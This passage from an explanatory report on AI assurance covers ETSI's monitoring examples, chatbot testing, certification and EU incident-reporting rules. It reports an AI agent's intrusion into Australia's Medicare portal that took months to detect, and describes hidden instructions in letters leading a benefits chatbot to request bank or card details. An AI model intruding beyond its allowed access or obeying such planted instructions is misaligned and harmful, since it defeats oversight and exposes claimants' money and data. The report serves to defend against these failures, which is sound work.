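One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal details. A scanner uses a language-processing model to find names, and pattern matching to find email addresses and telephone numbers. It runs every week and whenever a new version goes live. In the sample report, the scanner finds personal details in 0.3% of outputs and log entries, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the system's status is "conformant".

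The requirement allows no leaks, but the threshold allows them in fewer than 0.5% of entries. ETSI explains that scanners raise false alarms and that the fictional company considers this rate an acceptable risk. This is a reasonable way to run a scanner, but someone who sees only the word "conformant" could easily conclude that nothing leaked. If the benefits agency's chatbot produced 100,000 entries a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 apparent leaks, one of which might be the address of someone in hiding.

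The metric also counts only what the scanner finds. To check the scanner, a tester could plant 100 invented names and addresses in a copy of the logs. If the scanner found only 50 of them, and its other findings were all genuine, the true rate would be about 0.3% ÷ 0.5, or 0.6%, and the system should have failed. ETSI requires providers to identify the uncertainty in their measurements, including any from AI in the testing tools, but its sample report includes no margin of error.

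ETSI's other example monitors a model that forecasts sales. It uses the Population Stability Index, which measures how far current data have moved away from the training data:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the training data in category i, and aᵢ is that category's current share. Suppose half the questions used to test the benefits chatbot were about housing and half about disability, but 75% of claimants' questions are now about housing. The index is 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.27. In ETSI's example, a value of 0.27 exceeds the threshold of 0.20, and the company plans to retrain its model. The retrained model then needs its own tests.

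The agency can use an index like this to detect when its tests no longer resemble real use. It cannot use the index to find one malicious letter among 10,000 ordinary ones, because a single letter hardly changes the shares.

### What the agency can automate

Software can check the chatbot every day by comparing its model version number, standing instructions and permissions with the approved ones, and by logging in as one invented claimant and trying to open another's file. These checks have clear answers, and they would detect if a programmer mistakenly gave the chatbot too much access.

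The software can also upload the testers' saved letters every week and count the requests for bank details. This would show whether an update had reopened an old weakness, but it would be less useful for testing resistance to new attacks. Because human attackers have succeeded where automated searches failed, the agency should also hire people to attack the chatbot before launch, after each change of model and at least once a year.

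### Who checks the monitor

Under TS 104 008, the provider defines the scope, chooses the metrics and runs the measurement software. If it assesses itself, it also reviews the results and declares that the system conforms. An outside assessor can review the evidence and, where applicable, verify the provider's choice of scope and metrics.

ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the certification body's computers can renew or revoke automatically as they continuously read the provider's evidence. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly. But if a fault stops the provider's software from recording failures, the certification body's computers will keep renewing the certificate.

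The certification body can guard against this by planting failures without warning and checking that they appear in the evidence. It can also compare the evidence with complaints from claimants. It should be paid to have people do this work, because automatic renewal would otherwise tempt it to do without them.

The agency could also connect its monitoring to the model supplier's, since ETSI allows one system's assessment to use the status of a component made by another company. A supplier's status of "conformant" would cover only the metrics the supplier chose.

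### Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

Monitoring by one organisation does not alert others that use the same product. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are meant to help with this. They began on 11 September 2026 as planned, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from Ireland's NCSC. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the agency's reporting platform began operating the same day.

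Manufacturers have to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). A guide for businesses, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), gives the deadlines as 24 hours for the early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The European Commission notes that the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries' teams in exceptional cases, for instance if wider circulation might help attackers.

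Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The maker of a camera sold in 2024 must therefore report an attack on it, although Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) states that the act's rules on assessing new products apply only from 11 December 2027.

These duties probably do not cover the benefits agency's chatbot, which is not for sale, and may not cover the supplier's model if customers can use it only as an online service. The agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to report successful attacks on the model. If someone obtains a claimant's address through the chatbot, European data protection law normally gives the agency 72 hours to notify the regulator.

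Even for products the act covers, a manufacturer does not have to report a weakness that only researchers have exploited. It is also unclear how manufacturers should treat prompt injection. If criminals use a new hidden instruction against a model already known to be susceptible, a manufacturer could call this a newly exploited vulnerability or another case of an old one. If each manufacturer decides for itself, the number of reports will be a poor guide to which products are safer.

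The UK government also wants to learn about serious AI incidents and near misses. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that ministers would consider how to identify and report them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the organisations affected. Muncaster describes amendments to the bill as more definite than the official announcement does, but the announcement does not commit the government to any particular reporting duty.

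Near misses are worth reporting because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot ask for a card number and the claimant closes the page, nobody loses money, but the next claimant may provide one. The definition of a near miss would need to be narrow enough that organisations did not have to report every malicious letter the chatbot ignored.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. She also wanted better monitoring of AI agents while they run, because an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose. Organisations cannot report attacks they have not noticed, and if they notice too late, the evidence may already have been deleted. The company in ETSI's support-ticket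 example keeps its evidence for only 180 days.

### From a report to a withdrawn certificate

Suppose the stadium's face-recognition camera has an EUCC certificate that covers its login, and criminals start exploiting a flaw in that login. The manufacturer has to report this under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the European Commission's EUCC rules, it must also analyse how the flaw affects the certificate. If the camera probably no longer meets the certified requirements, the manufacturer sends its analysis to the certification body or the national authority.

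If the manufacturer can fix the flaw, it proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. The body may suspend the certificate during the review, for up to 42 days at first and no more than a year in total. While it is suspended, the manufacturer must tell buyers why and stop advertising the camera as certified. If the manufacturer cannot fix the flaw, and an attacker of the kind considered in the evaluation could exploit it, the body must withdraw the certificate.

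The EUCC requires the manufacturer to complete its analysis within a time appropriate to the danger, but sets no fixed deadline. The certification body could therefore learn of the flaw well after ENISA does, because its listed sources of information do not specifically include reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA and the national authorities could prevent this delay by forwarding reports about certified products to the certification body.

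National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked over five years (1 − 0.96⁵). They choose according to risk, so a product that worries them should have a higher chance.

There is good evidence that certification bodies respond to flaws by certifying repaired products. In 2024 a researcher disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software that let someone with physical access and expensive equipment copy a secret signing key. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software. The article does not mention withdrawals. A spokesperson for the office said some products could be updated while others might need "risk management".

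Evidence of withdrawals is much weaker. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggested that someone had ended them early. Only two had a publicly recorded vulnerability. The researchers concluded that suppliers mostly ended certificates for other reasons, but could not check this because the schemes did not publish reasons. Some maintenance reports also dismissed known vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation and left the explanation in a confidential document.

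Certification bodies may also miss some affected products. The researchers who discovered TPM-Fail, a flaw that leaked keys from security chips through small timing differences, named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable versions. The EUCC now requires the holder of a component's certificate to warn the holders of certificates that depend on it, which should help if the component's certificate holder knows who they are.

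Withdrawing a certificate can also cause problems. A government cannot replace millions of identity cards overnight, and the cards may still be safe for most purposes. Under an early draft of the EUCC, the certification body would have responded to a flaw by archiving the old certificate and issuing one with a lower level of resistance or a narrower scope. Eurosmart (2022), an industry association, objected that this approach had shortcomings for chip-based documents already in use. Its members make such products and would bear some of the cost, but the practical difficulty is real. However, keeping a certificate in force despite a serious flaw would be worse for new buyers, so the register should show the change even if existing cards stay in use.

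ENISA must publish whether each EUCC certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, so a buyer can check before signing a contract. The reason for a certificate's status may be harder to find. When a certificate is withdrawn, the holder must register vulnerabilities that are both publicly known and fixed. This duty does not cover a flaw that nobody can fix, even though such a flaw is one of the grounds for withdrawal, so the buyer should ask the certification body why the certificate was withdrawn.
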